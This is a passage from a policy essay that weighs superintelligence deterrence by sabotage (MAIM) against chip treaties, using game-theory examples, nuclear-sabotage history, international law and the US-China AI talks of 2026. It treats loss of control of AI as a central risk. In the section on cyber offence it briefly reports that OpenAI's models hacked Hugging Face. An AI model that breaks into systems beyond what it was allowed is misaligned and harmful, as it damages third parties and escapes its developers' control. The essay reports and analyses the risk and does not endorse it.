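### Whether saboteurs could still reach the project

A state that finds a dangerous project must also be able to disrupt it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can protect a frontier data centre from a determined superpower. No existing defence can reliably stop hypersonic missiles from hitting one above ground. Burying it would make construction take three to five times as long, adding several years, and would push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Engineers would have to cool the world's largest supercomputer underground, and would struggle to enlarge it if the project later needed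 ten times as many chips. Rivals could interfere during construction, and the finished site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

The delay is the strongest part of this argument, because a state that spent years digging could fall behind one that didn't. The cost is less persuasive, because a superpower expecting a strategic monopoly might well pay several hundred billion dollars to protect the project.

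Wildeford and Delaney raise the possibility that developers will instead learn to train a model across many sites. Saboteurs would then have to find and disable a large part of the network, and the owner could move the work elsewhere. Delaney notes that AI hardware is still highly centralised and that dispersing it would cost the leader time. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that progress in hardware and algorithms will probably make any deterrence regime temporary. The same progress would make a treaty harder to enforce, which is why the proposed treaty would restrict research.

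Governments may also protect their AI industries for ordinary reasons of national security. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict and protecting American progress from disruption by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Hendrycks and colleagues think fortification makes an attack more likely, whereas Frelinger and Mueller think resilience promotes stability. If governments followed their advice, saboteurs would have fewer easy targets.

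Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project, even now. In MIRI's essay, he points out that developers monitor training closely, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version of the model. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which continued more slowly. He admits that this is a small sample, and the results of a game depend partly on what its designers assume. Slowing a rival might be enough for Hendrycks and Khoja, who want MAIM to gain some years. It would help much less against a recursion a few weeks from finishing.

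AI is also changing how hard it is to attack and defend computers. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage against critical infrastructure, because operators often leave known flaws unrepaired for years. Programs that get frequent updates, such as web browsers, resist attacks better. An AI company can repair its own software quickly but may depend on suppliers who can't. Scher and colleagues expect a period in which AI can attack systems that nobody has yet secured, even if it eventually favours defenders.

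Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a technology start-up. The incident is evidence that AI can help an attacker, but it doesn't show what would happen if the defender had equally good AI and expected an attack.

The state closest to superintelligence would normally also have the best AI for defending itself. This matters for MAIM because a rival's chances of successful sabotage could be good at first and get worse as the project's AI improved itself. The rival would then have reason to attack early, when it was least sure that the project was dangerous.

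### What inspectors can verify now

To check on AI, officials can already compare sales records with the chips in a building, seal equipment and install tamper-evident cameras. Scher and colleagues don't think remote methods are reliable enough yet, so they would begin with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips.

Hendrycks and colleagues are more hopeful about the chips themselves. Officials could locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to travel between it and several known points. That is usually precise enough to identify the country, but not the building. Chips could also be designed to stop working without regular permission, connect only to approved chips, or block unauthorised model training. The H100 already has security features that a software update might adapt for some of these purposes.

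Scher and colleagues reply that an owner could decline to install the update. They also think remote attestation, in which a chip sends cryptographic proof of its state to someone elsewhere, is still at an early stage. An owner could probably defeat even a mature version if inspectors had never located the chips, so inspectors have to search for existing chips first.

The most detailed survey of the field is probably *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Mauricio Baker and colleagues published in July 2025. They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance at sites with thousands of advanced chips. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several of these checks at once. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually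 verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices.

An agreement signed soon would therefore depend heavily on inspectors inside data centres. They could count the chips with some confidence, and keeping the connections between groups of chips slow would help them prevent large training runs. They would find it much harder to confirm that permitted models were not being used for forbidden research. States relying on MAIM would have to make much the same judgement without inspectors on site.

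## Whether threats of sabotage prevent a race or start a war

Even if saboteurs can find and damage a rival's project, deterrence works only if the rival concludes that a bid for superintelligence is a bad gamble and the state making the threat is willing to wait while the rival decides. MAIM's critics doubt that either condition would be met.

### The rival's gamble

A simple illustrative model, with invented numbers and found in neither proposal, helps to sort out their objections. A government is deciding whether to bid for superintelligence. If the bid succeeds, the government gains V. With probability q, saboteurs stop the bid and the government loses L, the money and equipment it put in. Holding back is worth 0.

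The bid is worth (1 − q)V − qL on average. This is negative when q exceeds V/(V + L), in which case the government does better to hold back. If V is 100 and L is 10, the chance of sabotage must be above about 91% to make holding back the better choice. If L rises to 100, it only has to be above 50%.

A risk of losing control makes a bid less valuable. Suppose the government values success at 100 and thinks losing control of its AI would be ten times as bad, a loss of 1,000. If an undisturbed bid leads to loss of control with probability r, it is worth 100(1 − r) − 1,000r, which replaces V.

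| Chance of losing control | Value of an undisturbed bid | Sabotage needed if failure costs 10 | Sabotage needed if failure costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | above 91% | above 50% |
| 5% | 45 | above 82% | above 31% |
| 8% | 12 | above 55% | above 11% |
| 10% | −10 | none | none |

Above about 9%, the government would hold back without any threat. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reached a related result with more elaborate games, in which adding the risks of misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. The government's choice depends on its own estimate of the danger, so leaders who believe their engineers have solved the control problem are in the top row even if they are wrong.

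### What a failed bid costs

In a RAND commentary of March 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that a government loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, because it loses the programme either way. In the model, this makes L tiny. If L is 1, the chance of sabotage has to exceed 99% for the threat to deter the government.

The model supports Hendrycks and Khoja's reply that the threat can still steer a racing government towards safer methods. For example, a recursion might bring a prize of 100 but face a 90% chance of sabotage, while a slower method might bring 60 and face a 30% chance. With L at 10, the recursion is worth 1 on average and the slower method 39. The government would therefore choose the slower method, but it would still be racing.

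The RAND argument also leaves out the ordinary AI business that a government keeps by holding back. MAIM would let states go on running ordinary AI services, so a state that avoided a recursion would keep its data centres and their customers. If a rival wrecked the buildings, the state would lose these as well as the recursion. Holding back and being sabotaged lead to similar losses only when the sabotage is subtle, for example when it spoils a training run but leaves the chips intact.

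David Abecassis objects in the MIRI essay that a state would lose too little from sabotage to give up such an enormous prize. If sabotage only slows projects down, as he expects, it may not deter a state that hopes to dominate the world. Suppose that 90% of attacks hit their target but half of the damaged projects recover and succeed. The chance of stopping a bid is then only 45%, and if the prize is worth 100, the state's loss L from a failed bid must be above 122 to deter it. Losing a project worth less than the prize can't amount to that much, so the saboteur has to threaten something else, such as the rival's power grid or armed forces. Abecassis warns that this would turn a fairly stable threat of denial into a much more dangerous threat of punishment.

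If a saboteur instead attacked again each time a project recovered, with the same odds every time, the chance of stopping the project would rise to about 82%. This assumes that the victim learns nothing from the earlier attacks and doesn't hit back.

Abecassis grants that leaders often dislike risk, and that some would refuse a gamble that looked favourable on average. But he thinks fear of a rival could make them accept risks they would normally avoid. A government might even leave its AI companies alone for fear that any intervention would spoil its chance of winning the race.

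### Whether saboteurs would carry out the threat

Wildeford and Delaney point out that nuclear deterrence works because the victim knows who attacked and can almost certainly retaliate. Neither may be true of attacks involving AI, which could imitate another country's coding style and methods. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution.

This is a good answer about deterring the AI project, but it doesn't address what happens after an attack, when an angry government may blame the wrong country. It also doesn't address Wildeford and Delaney's more serious objection, that the rival can deter the saboteur. They note that under the 2018 American nuclear posture review, the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer some risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. If sabotage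 would work 90% of the time but the rival sees only a 50% chance that anyone will attempt it, q is again 45%.

Supporters of MAIM would say that the escalation ladder addresses this, because a state can begin with attacks that it can deny. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller agrees that threats of retaliation may do little to stop an attacker who expects to stay hidden. He adds that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less. So although hidden attacks are the most likely kind, they are less likely than larger ones to stop a determined state.

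In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states would have easier options, such as blocking the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. But most of that hardware comes from Taiwan, so blocking it could start a war, and the blockading state might run short of chips itself.

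Poor visibility weakens the threat further. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge, and he worries about sudden leaps that catch other states off guard. Every project that saboteurs fail to notice lowers q. Mistaken attacks on harmless projects also weaken deterrence, which requires a believable promise to leave such projects alone. If V and L are both 100 and a state that holds back still has a 30% chance of being attacked, restraint is worth −30 instead of 0, and q has to rise from 50% to 65% to deter racing.

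Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would also be dangerous without MAIM, and that MAIM's inspections would at least reduce the danger.

### Whether restraint can last

Some critics claim that MAIM has no stable equilibrium, meaning that under any arrangement, at least one side could do better by changing course alone. They assume that the value of winning the race could be infinite, in which case any chance of winning outweighs any finite loss and racing is always better than restraint.

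If racing were always best, however, a race between both sides would be an equilibrium, though a terrible one. The assumption of an infinite prize is also too strong, because a government that held it would accept a nuclear war for a one-in-a-million chance of superintelligence, and nothing could deter it.

With finite numbers, both restraint and a race can be stable. Let V and L both be 100 again, and suppose that if its rival races, a government loses another 100 unless its own bid succeeds. A 50% chance of sabotage is enough to deter a government whose rival holds back, but it takes 67% to deter one whose rival races, because that government has more to lose by not racing. If the chance is 60%, each government will hold back if it expects the other to and race if it doesn't, so one false report that the other side had started could lead both to race.

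Delaney has estimated how likely MAIM is to work in practice, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he thinks there is about a 60% chance that it would do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives MAIM about a 25% chance of working. The same numbers imply a 17% chance that China would attack on this scale and the United States would refuse to back down. These are one researcher's judgements, and a refusal need not lead to war, but the second figure is uncomfortably close to the first.

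### Why a saboteur might attack too early

In the model so far, sabotage happens with a given probability. But the saboteur also has a choice, and may prefer to act before the rival crosses a redline.

James Fearon pointed out that a rising state can't commit itself to restraint. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. In a war this year, each would have an even chance of winning all of it but would lose 15 in the fighting, so each can expect 35 from war. If one state then builds superintelligence, the other's chance of winning falls to 10% and its expected gain from war falls to −5. Both would do better than fighting now if the leading state kept a promise to give the other 45 permanently. But once it had superintelligence, it could offer almost nothing and the weaker state would have to accept. A weaker state that foresees this has reason to fight now.

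Mueller gives Japan in 1941 as an example of a state that started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. The United States, Britain and the Netherlands had cut off most of its oil, and its reserves were running down. Japanese leaders attacked even though many of them doubted they could win a long war. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in AI might feel similarly desperate.

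Waiting puts a saboteur at a disadvantage if the project will become harder to stop. Suppose a state's intelligence service sees a 30% chance that a project is dangerous. A dangerous project would do 100 units of harm if it succeeded, and retaliation for an attack would do an expected 20 units of harm to the state. Sabotage would work 80% of the time now but only 30% of the time in six months, when the service will know for certain whether the project is dangerous. Attacking now would prevent an average of 24 units of harm, for a net gain of 4. If the state waited and attacked only if the project proved dangerous, its average net gain would be 3. The state does slightly better to attack at once, even though seven in ten attacks made on such evidence would hit a harmless project.

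If the project stayed exposed, so that sabotage would still work half the time after six months, the state would gain 9 by waiting, which would be the better choice. This is a strong argument for MAIM's advice against fortifying data centres, but leaving them exposed also lowers the cost of attacking. Mueller notes that when this cost is very low, a state may attempt an attack even if it will probably fail. If the cost fell from 20 to 2, the state would gain 22 by attacking now and about 14 by waiting, even if the project stayed exposed.

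The leader might attack as well. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals. A state slightly ahead could sabotage its nearest competitor to keep its lead, and claim to be enforcing MAIM.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped much of American thinking about nuclear strategy, described how the fear of being attacked can lead someone to attack first. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagined a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Two governments with saboteurs inside each other's data centres could be in a similar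 position, each afraid that the other would disable its AI first.

Schelling also explained how a government can make a threat that it would be mad to carry out deliberately. It can take a step that might get out of hand and leave the other side to decide whether to run the risk. A cyberattack on a data centre that also cuts power to a city makes war more likely, even though it isn't a decision to start one. The upper rungs of MAIM's ladder work this way, so they frighten a nuclear-armed rival only to the extent that they could lead to disaster.

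Fearon doubts that AI will change the balance of power enough to justify such fears. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even a state with artificial general intelligence couldn't reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, because it couldn't test such a complex operation and the rival could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. Invading or coercing a nuclear power would remain extremely dangerous. If he is right, fear of domination gives China and the United States much less reason to sabotage each other, though they could still fear losing control of the AI. Mueller answers that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could start a war as easily as a justified one.

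### Whether the threat or the race is to blame

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from racing to superintelligence, and that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and don't cooperate. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman used game theory to study the race itself, without treating MAIM as the problem. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they concluded that the race would raise the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of AI, and of damage to liberal democracy.

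This defence is convincing about the motive for sabotage, since a state could fear a rival's superintelligence without any published theory of deterrence. It is less convincing about the means and the expectations, because adopting MAIM would change both. Governments would build more tools for sabotage, leave their own projects open to it, and commit themselves in advance to act. A government that had announced a redline would look weak if it let a rival cross it, even if the evidence was poor. Mazarr fears what he and his RAND colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia.

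However, even without MAIM, governments would have spies and hackers, but they would have fewer ways to tell each other what an attack meant. Whether MAIM makes war less likely therefore depends on which parts of it governments adopt. Talks, agreed escalation ladders and inspections would probably help. Better sabotage without them would probably make war more likely, and it is easier to adopt because it doesn't need anyone else's consent.

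Mazarr proposes nearly the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI, while making their AI industries and societies more resilient. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly over many small steps, so that neither side faces a single moment when it must act or lose. He concedes that promises alone would not be enough because the two governments trust each other so little. His plan also does little about a project heading for a loss of control, and resilience would make such a project harder to stop.

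Other contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the long, ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence is the most dangerous because states may misjudge one another. She thinks a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks speed leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. In the earlier example, a faster race would leave less time for a state to act on bad information, but also less time for inspectors to supply better information.

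### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

No state is known to have sabotaged a rival's bid for superintelligence, so attacks on nuclear programmes are the nearest thing to a record.

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel's government said the raid had stopped Iraq from making nuclear bombs. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who later studied Iraqi sources, found that before the raid Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons capability without a well-organised programme. Afterwards Saddam Hussein committed to a secret weapons programme based on enriching uranium. Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist whose accounts some colleagues have disputed, said the programme's staff grew from 400 to 7,000.

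Foreign intelligence agencies missed most of this work until inspectors uncovered it after the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq may have been only a few years from a bomb. The raid denied Iraq one route to plutonium, and Iraq never built a weapon, but ending the programme took a war and years of intrusive inspections. Israel had more success in Syria in 2007, when it destroyed a suspected reactor that Syria apparently never rebuilt. Neither government publicly acknowledged at the time what Israel had hit, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate.

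Stuxnet, which reports attribute to the United States and Israel, probably broke about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Some American officials estimated that the wider sabotage campaign had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by eighteen months to two years. Outside analysts were more sceptical, because Iran replaced the machines within months and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. By 2013, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed, roughly twice as many as before the attack.

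A negotiated agreement limited Iran's nuclear program more than sabotage did. In 2015 Iran agreed to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges and almost all its enriched uranium, under close inspection. Supporters of coercion can argue that sabotage and sanctions helped persuade Iran to negotiate. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. Two days after sabotage caused an explosion that cut power at Natanz in April 2021, Iran openly accelerated its program, announcing that it would enrich uranium to 60%, much closer to weapons grade than ever before.

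Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites again on 13 June 2025 and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. On 22 June American bombers dropped fourteen of the largest conventional bombs in the US arsenal on the underground plants at Fordow and Natanz, while a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. President Donald Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites. In an early assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years.

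Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire on 24 June. It then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Before the war, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. The attacks on Iran destroyed a great deal of equipment, but months later inspectors still couldn't confirm where the uranium was.

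In March 2026, during another conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Data centres had become targets in an ordinary war before any government was known to have attacked one to stop superintelligence from being built.

### How far these cases apply to nuclear-armed rivals

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and their attackers could fly over them with little opposition. The United States and China would each have to consider how the other might respond to sabotage. American officials faced a milder version of this problem in 1964, when they considered attacking China before it had a bomb and chose not to.

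India and Pakistan came closer to being two rivals who could hurt each other badly. During the 1980s Indian officials considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. Instead, the two countries agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of those sites every January since 1992. The agreement has survived several armed clashes. It resembles Mazarr's promise of restraint more than MAIM, although neither country expects its nuclear programme to give it control over the other.

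Other differences favour saboteurs. The largest data centres stand above ground, and a country that lost its best AI chips couldn't easily replace them without Taiwan. Enriched uranium is still dangerous when hidden in a tunnel, but chips are useful only with large amounts of power. A year's delay might also matter more in AI than it did in Iraq, if governments used the time to negotiate. But copies of an AI model's weights and its developers' knowledge would survive the destruction of a building.

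The nuclear cases are better evidence about how governments respond than about how quickly they recover. Iraq hid its work and expanded it. Iran did both at different times, and also negotiated. Syria seems to have stopped. An AI power that responded as Iraq did would give its research more money and move it into secret facilities, which would undo the openness that MAIM relies on.

### How international law treats preventive sabotage

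The United Nations Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against each other, except when the Security Council authorises it or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may also act just before an attack arrives. They often cite a formula from an Anglo-American dispute over the steamer *Caroline* in the 1830s, which requires the need for self-defence to be instant and overwhelming and to leave no time for deliberation. Mueller describes the usual position as being that pre-emptive war may be legal but merely preventive war usually isn't.

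Firing missiles at a data centre because its owner might one day build a superintelligence would almost certainly be illegal. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a "clear violation of the Charter of the United Nations". The council passed no such resolution about the American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but the United States could have vetoed one, so the lack of a resolution is weak evidence that the strikes were legal.

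Hendrycks and Khoja claim that a bid for dominance could itself count as an act of war. This is hard to defend under present law, because training an AI isn't an armed attack, even if its owner hopes to use it for one later. Their argument would be stronger near the end of a recursion, if there were good evidence that the owner intended to attack. It would be weaker if the danger were a loss of control, because an accident is hard to describe as an attack by another state.

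Cyberattacks are harder to classify. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), an influential but unofficial guide to the law of cyber conflict, classifies Stuxnet as a use of force because it destroyed equipment. Its experts disagreed about whether the attack was serious enough to count as an armed attack, which would have entitled Iran to respond with force. Malware that merely made an AI perform badly might fall below both thresholds. It could still violate the victim's sovereignty or the rule against intervening in another state's affairs, though governments disagree about how those rules apply online. International law generally does not forbid spying, the lowest rung of the ladder, though the victim's own courts may punish a captured spy.

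A state that commits sabotage might also plead necessity, which can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if the act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. A runaway AI could conceivably be such a peril. But necessity can't excuse aggression or an act that would seriously damage another state's essential interests, so the plea would mainly help defend limited sabotage.

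International law is a particular problem for MAIM because MAIM depends on making threats openly. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening to use force is illegal whenever using it would be. A government could secretly prepare to bomb a data centre without breaking this rule, but it would probably break the rule by telling its rival about the plan, as the theory recommends.

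## Whether rival powers would join a chip treaty and keep to it

A treaty avoids MAIM's legal problem because states that sign it consent to its limits and inspections. But the United States and China would first have to agree to give up AI that might decide their rivalry and to let in each other's inspectors. Each would also need good reason to think the other was complying.

### The objection that a treaty would be toothless

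Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the abilities it would forbid, and because a treaty that nobody could verify would be ineffective. They also expect states to break any treaty not backed by a threat of force, and expect some to proceed to an intelligence recursion.

The history of arms control supports the case for verification. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspectors who might have found it. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, by contrast, the superpowers destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 while inspectors from the other side watched. Those inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. Several years later, Russia first tested a missile that the United States would call a violation. Inspectors might have missed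 it anyway, because they visited only declared sites.

The INF Treaty also suggests that the claim about force is too strong. Neither superpower threatened to bomb the other's missile factories. Each had reason to comply because the other could start building missiles again. But that threat deters cheating only if the other side has time to catch up, and a secret AI project might not leave enough time. Scher and colleagues therefore add sanctions and, as a last resort, force. Those threats would worry a small country more than the United States or China, which could each veto the Executive Council's decisions and retaliate against an attacker.

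The point about military demand is the strongest. A limit on the size of training runs applies before an AI becomes dangerous, so governments would not be tempted by a finished weapon. But defence ministries can still foresee what larger models might do, and would probably oppose the limit from the start. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), China's latest five-year plan calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins".

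### Why inspection can put states off

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control agreements are rare mainly because they require monitoring, such as inspections. Two rivals should both prefer an agreement to build less, since building up their forces equally leaves them no safer and a good deal poorer. But monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, and not so much that an enemy learns how to attack or coerce it. Often no level of monitoring does both.

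Suppose a treaty is worth 40 to each of two governments, and neither will trust it unless inspectors would catch 80% of violations. If inspections that thorough would expose secrets worth 60 to each government, neither will sign, even though both want the treaty and neither plans to cheat. If better inspection methods cut that loss to 20, both will sign.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on the great powers between the world wars, the superpowers in the Cold War, and Iraq after 1991. Iraq had destroyed most of its forbidden weapons by the end of 1991 but kept obstructing inspectors because it suspected them of helping its enemies plan attacks. The suspicion had some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. In the Cold War, satellites eased the problem because each superpower could use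 them to count the other's missile silos without learning much about how the missiles worked. The first superpower agreement on long-range missiles, in 1972, limited launchers, which could be counted by satellite.

How much a country would have to reveal about a monitored data centre would depend on what inspectors had to check. Counting chips reveals the size of the site and the type of hardware, much of which a foreign intelligence service may already know. Checking that slow cables connect the groups of chips reveals little more. But to confirm what the chips are doing, inspectors may have to rerun some of the work, which can require the model's weights and its customers' data. They would learn even more if they had to check that nobody was using a permitted model for forbidden research, because they might need to read researchers' code and messages.

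A rival could exploit this to copy a training method and use it after leaving the treaty. If the armed forces used the same data centre, the rival might learn which targets they were studying. It would also see how the site got its power and cooling, which would be useful to a saboteur.

The United States would have more to lose from exposing its algorithms, while China might be more reluctant to let Americans count its chips. The count could show how many chips China had smuggled in and how good its domestic ones were, and Washington could use this information to tighten its export controls.

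The treaty would make some stolen secrets less valuable, because a country that copied a better training method couldn't lawfully use it in a large run. Satellites can already find the largest data centres, so admitting inspectors would reveal little about where the sites are. The trade-off between inspection and secrecy is mild for counting chips but severe for policing research. Devices that reported only whether a site was complying would help, but engineers have yet to build and test many of them.

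### How MIRI hopes to bring states in

Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will for their agreement. They offer it as a goal to work towards and a text to have ready if leaders become alarmed. They also point out that a government needn't believe in AI takeover to support a halt, since it would also slow mass unemployment, misuse by criminals and disruption of the military balance. But a government worried only about jobs might not think slower AI progress is worth accepting foreign inspectors and a ban on research.

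The staged plan partly answers Coe and Vaynman. The early stages ask for declarations and talks, which reveal little, and both countries could test ways of checking compliance before depending on them. A state that found the inspections too revealing could stop before giving up anything important.

Under the agreement, the United States and China would each judge for itself whether the other was complying, using its own intelligence as well as the shared inspections. Neither would have to trust an international body's verdict, which makes the evidence easier to believe. But this also brings back the problem of exposure, because each country's spies would be studying the same sites that it might later want to sabotage.

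MIRI lists several ways that countries outside the treaty could cause trouble even if they never built superintelligence. Members would have to pay to monitor them, which might deter small countries from joining. Companies in member states could move forbidden research abroad, and a few leading researchers who emigrated could greatly strengthen an outside project. Firms that didn't pay for compliance could undercut those that did, and the undercut firms would then lobby their governments to stay out of the treaty. If members spotted a rush to superintelligence and doubted that they could stop it, they might leave and join the race.

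MIRI's main answer is to keep chips away from countries outside the treaty. The supply chain runs through so few companies that these countries would struggle to build their own, and the chips they already had would wear out or become obsolete. Members would also forbid their citizens and companies from funding, teaching or otherwise assisting banned research anywhere. They would pay former AI developers to move into safer work, so an outside government would have to pay more to hire them. People who did dangerous research in a country outside the treaty would risk arrest.

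Countries that joined could use the members' computing clusters for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. Those that stayed out would face trade restrictions, including bans on importing their AI services.

This is persuasive for countries that have few chips and depend on trade with the United States or China. MIRI's historical examples are less encouraging. MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as ways to deal with a country that defies a nonproliferation agreement. But North Korea built its bomb despite the sanctions, and one such failure would defeat the purpose of a chip treaty. A better reason for optimism is that a frontier AI project needs far more imported hardware than a small nuclear arsenal does.

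A chip treaty would not work without both leading powers. If China stayed out, it could keep developing its own chips and perhaps supply other countries that had refused to join.

### Whether restraint is rational for both powers

Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Just Security, November 2026) that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In the second part, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier*, they add that governments can limit how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that independent auditors can check.

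Whether restraint is rational depends on how each government ranks the possible outcomes. Game theorists often describe an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race. Root began with such a game, in which cooperation between the United States and China produced the most economic growth, yet each chose to sabotage the other.

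Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think the competition looks more like a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each does best to hunt the stag if the other will and a rabbit otherwise, so the only obstacle to cooperation is doubt about what the other will do.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two games differ. Each government gets 0 if both hold back, 100 if it wins the race, and −100 if its rival wins. If whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, both governments get −1,000. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first. The example leaves out sabotage and inspections. The last column shows how likely the rival must be to hold back before a government should hold back too.

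| Chance of losing control | Race alone | Both race | Only the rival races | Confidence in the rival needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | −50 | −145 | none is enough |
| 10% | −10 | −100 | −190 | 90% |
| 15% | −65 | −150 | −235 | 57% |
| 20% | −120 | −200 | −280 | 40% |

If a single project has a 5% chance of disaster, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and a government would race even if it were certain that its rival had stopped. Above about 9%, the game becomes a stag hunt, and restraint makes sense for a government that trusts its rival enough. Martin and Kelly's conclusion holds in this range, provided each side has grounds for that trust. A stronger version would hold if two hurried projects were much more dangerous than one. For example, if one project had a 20% chance of disaster and a second raised the chance above 28%, restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival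 did.

Many people who favour racing believe that the first country to finish wins everything. An essay for the Lowy Institute calls the result a "suicide region", where both governments know the technology is unsafe but fear the other's success more. It argues that they will rationally ignore the risk, because the whole world shares it while only the winner gets the prize. In the example, this means raising both the prize for winning and the harm from losing the race to 1,000, the same as the harm from losing control. A government would then race even if its rival had stopped, unless it thought the chance of disaster was above 50%.

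The winner-takes-all view weakens the case for restraint, but the risk still matters. Ignoring the risk makes sense only if the rival will take it anyway, and a treaty is an attempt to change what the rival does. An essay in Lawfare rejects the conclusion that the United States must win the race. It argues that two countries have more reason to call a truce when they are nearly level in a contest for a powerful military technology. Neither can then be confident of winning, though the narrow gap may also tempt each to think that one more push would be enough to win.

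Inspections can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance of disaster is 5%, and a government that gets caught must stop its project and loses 50, cheating is no longer worthwhile once inspectors can catch 47% of secret projects. With the winner-takes-all figures, they would have to catch about 95%. This difference is why the two camps disagree so much about whether verification is good enough.

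Leaders also have to believe in the danger. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump called the technology "almost completely good" at a summit in November. A president with this view is near the top of the table, where reassurance about China wouldn't persuade him to stop.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The two governments held their first talks on AI under this arrangement in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the talks. Later that month, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

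The American statement calls the US-China talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) says "AI". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean that the governments have agreed to discuss superintelligence in the stricter sense.

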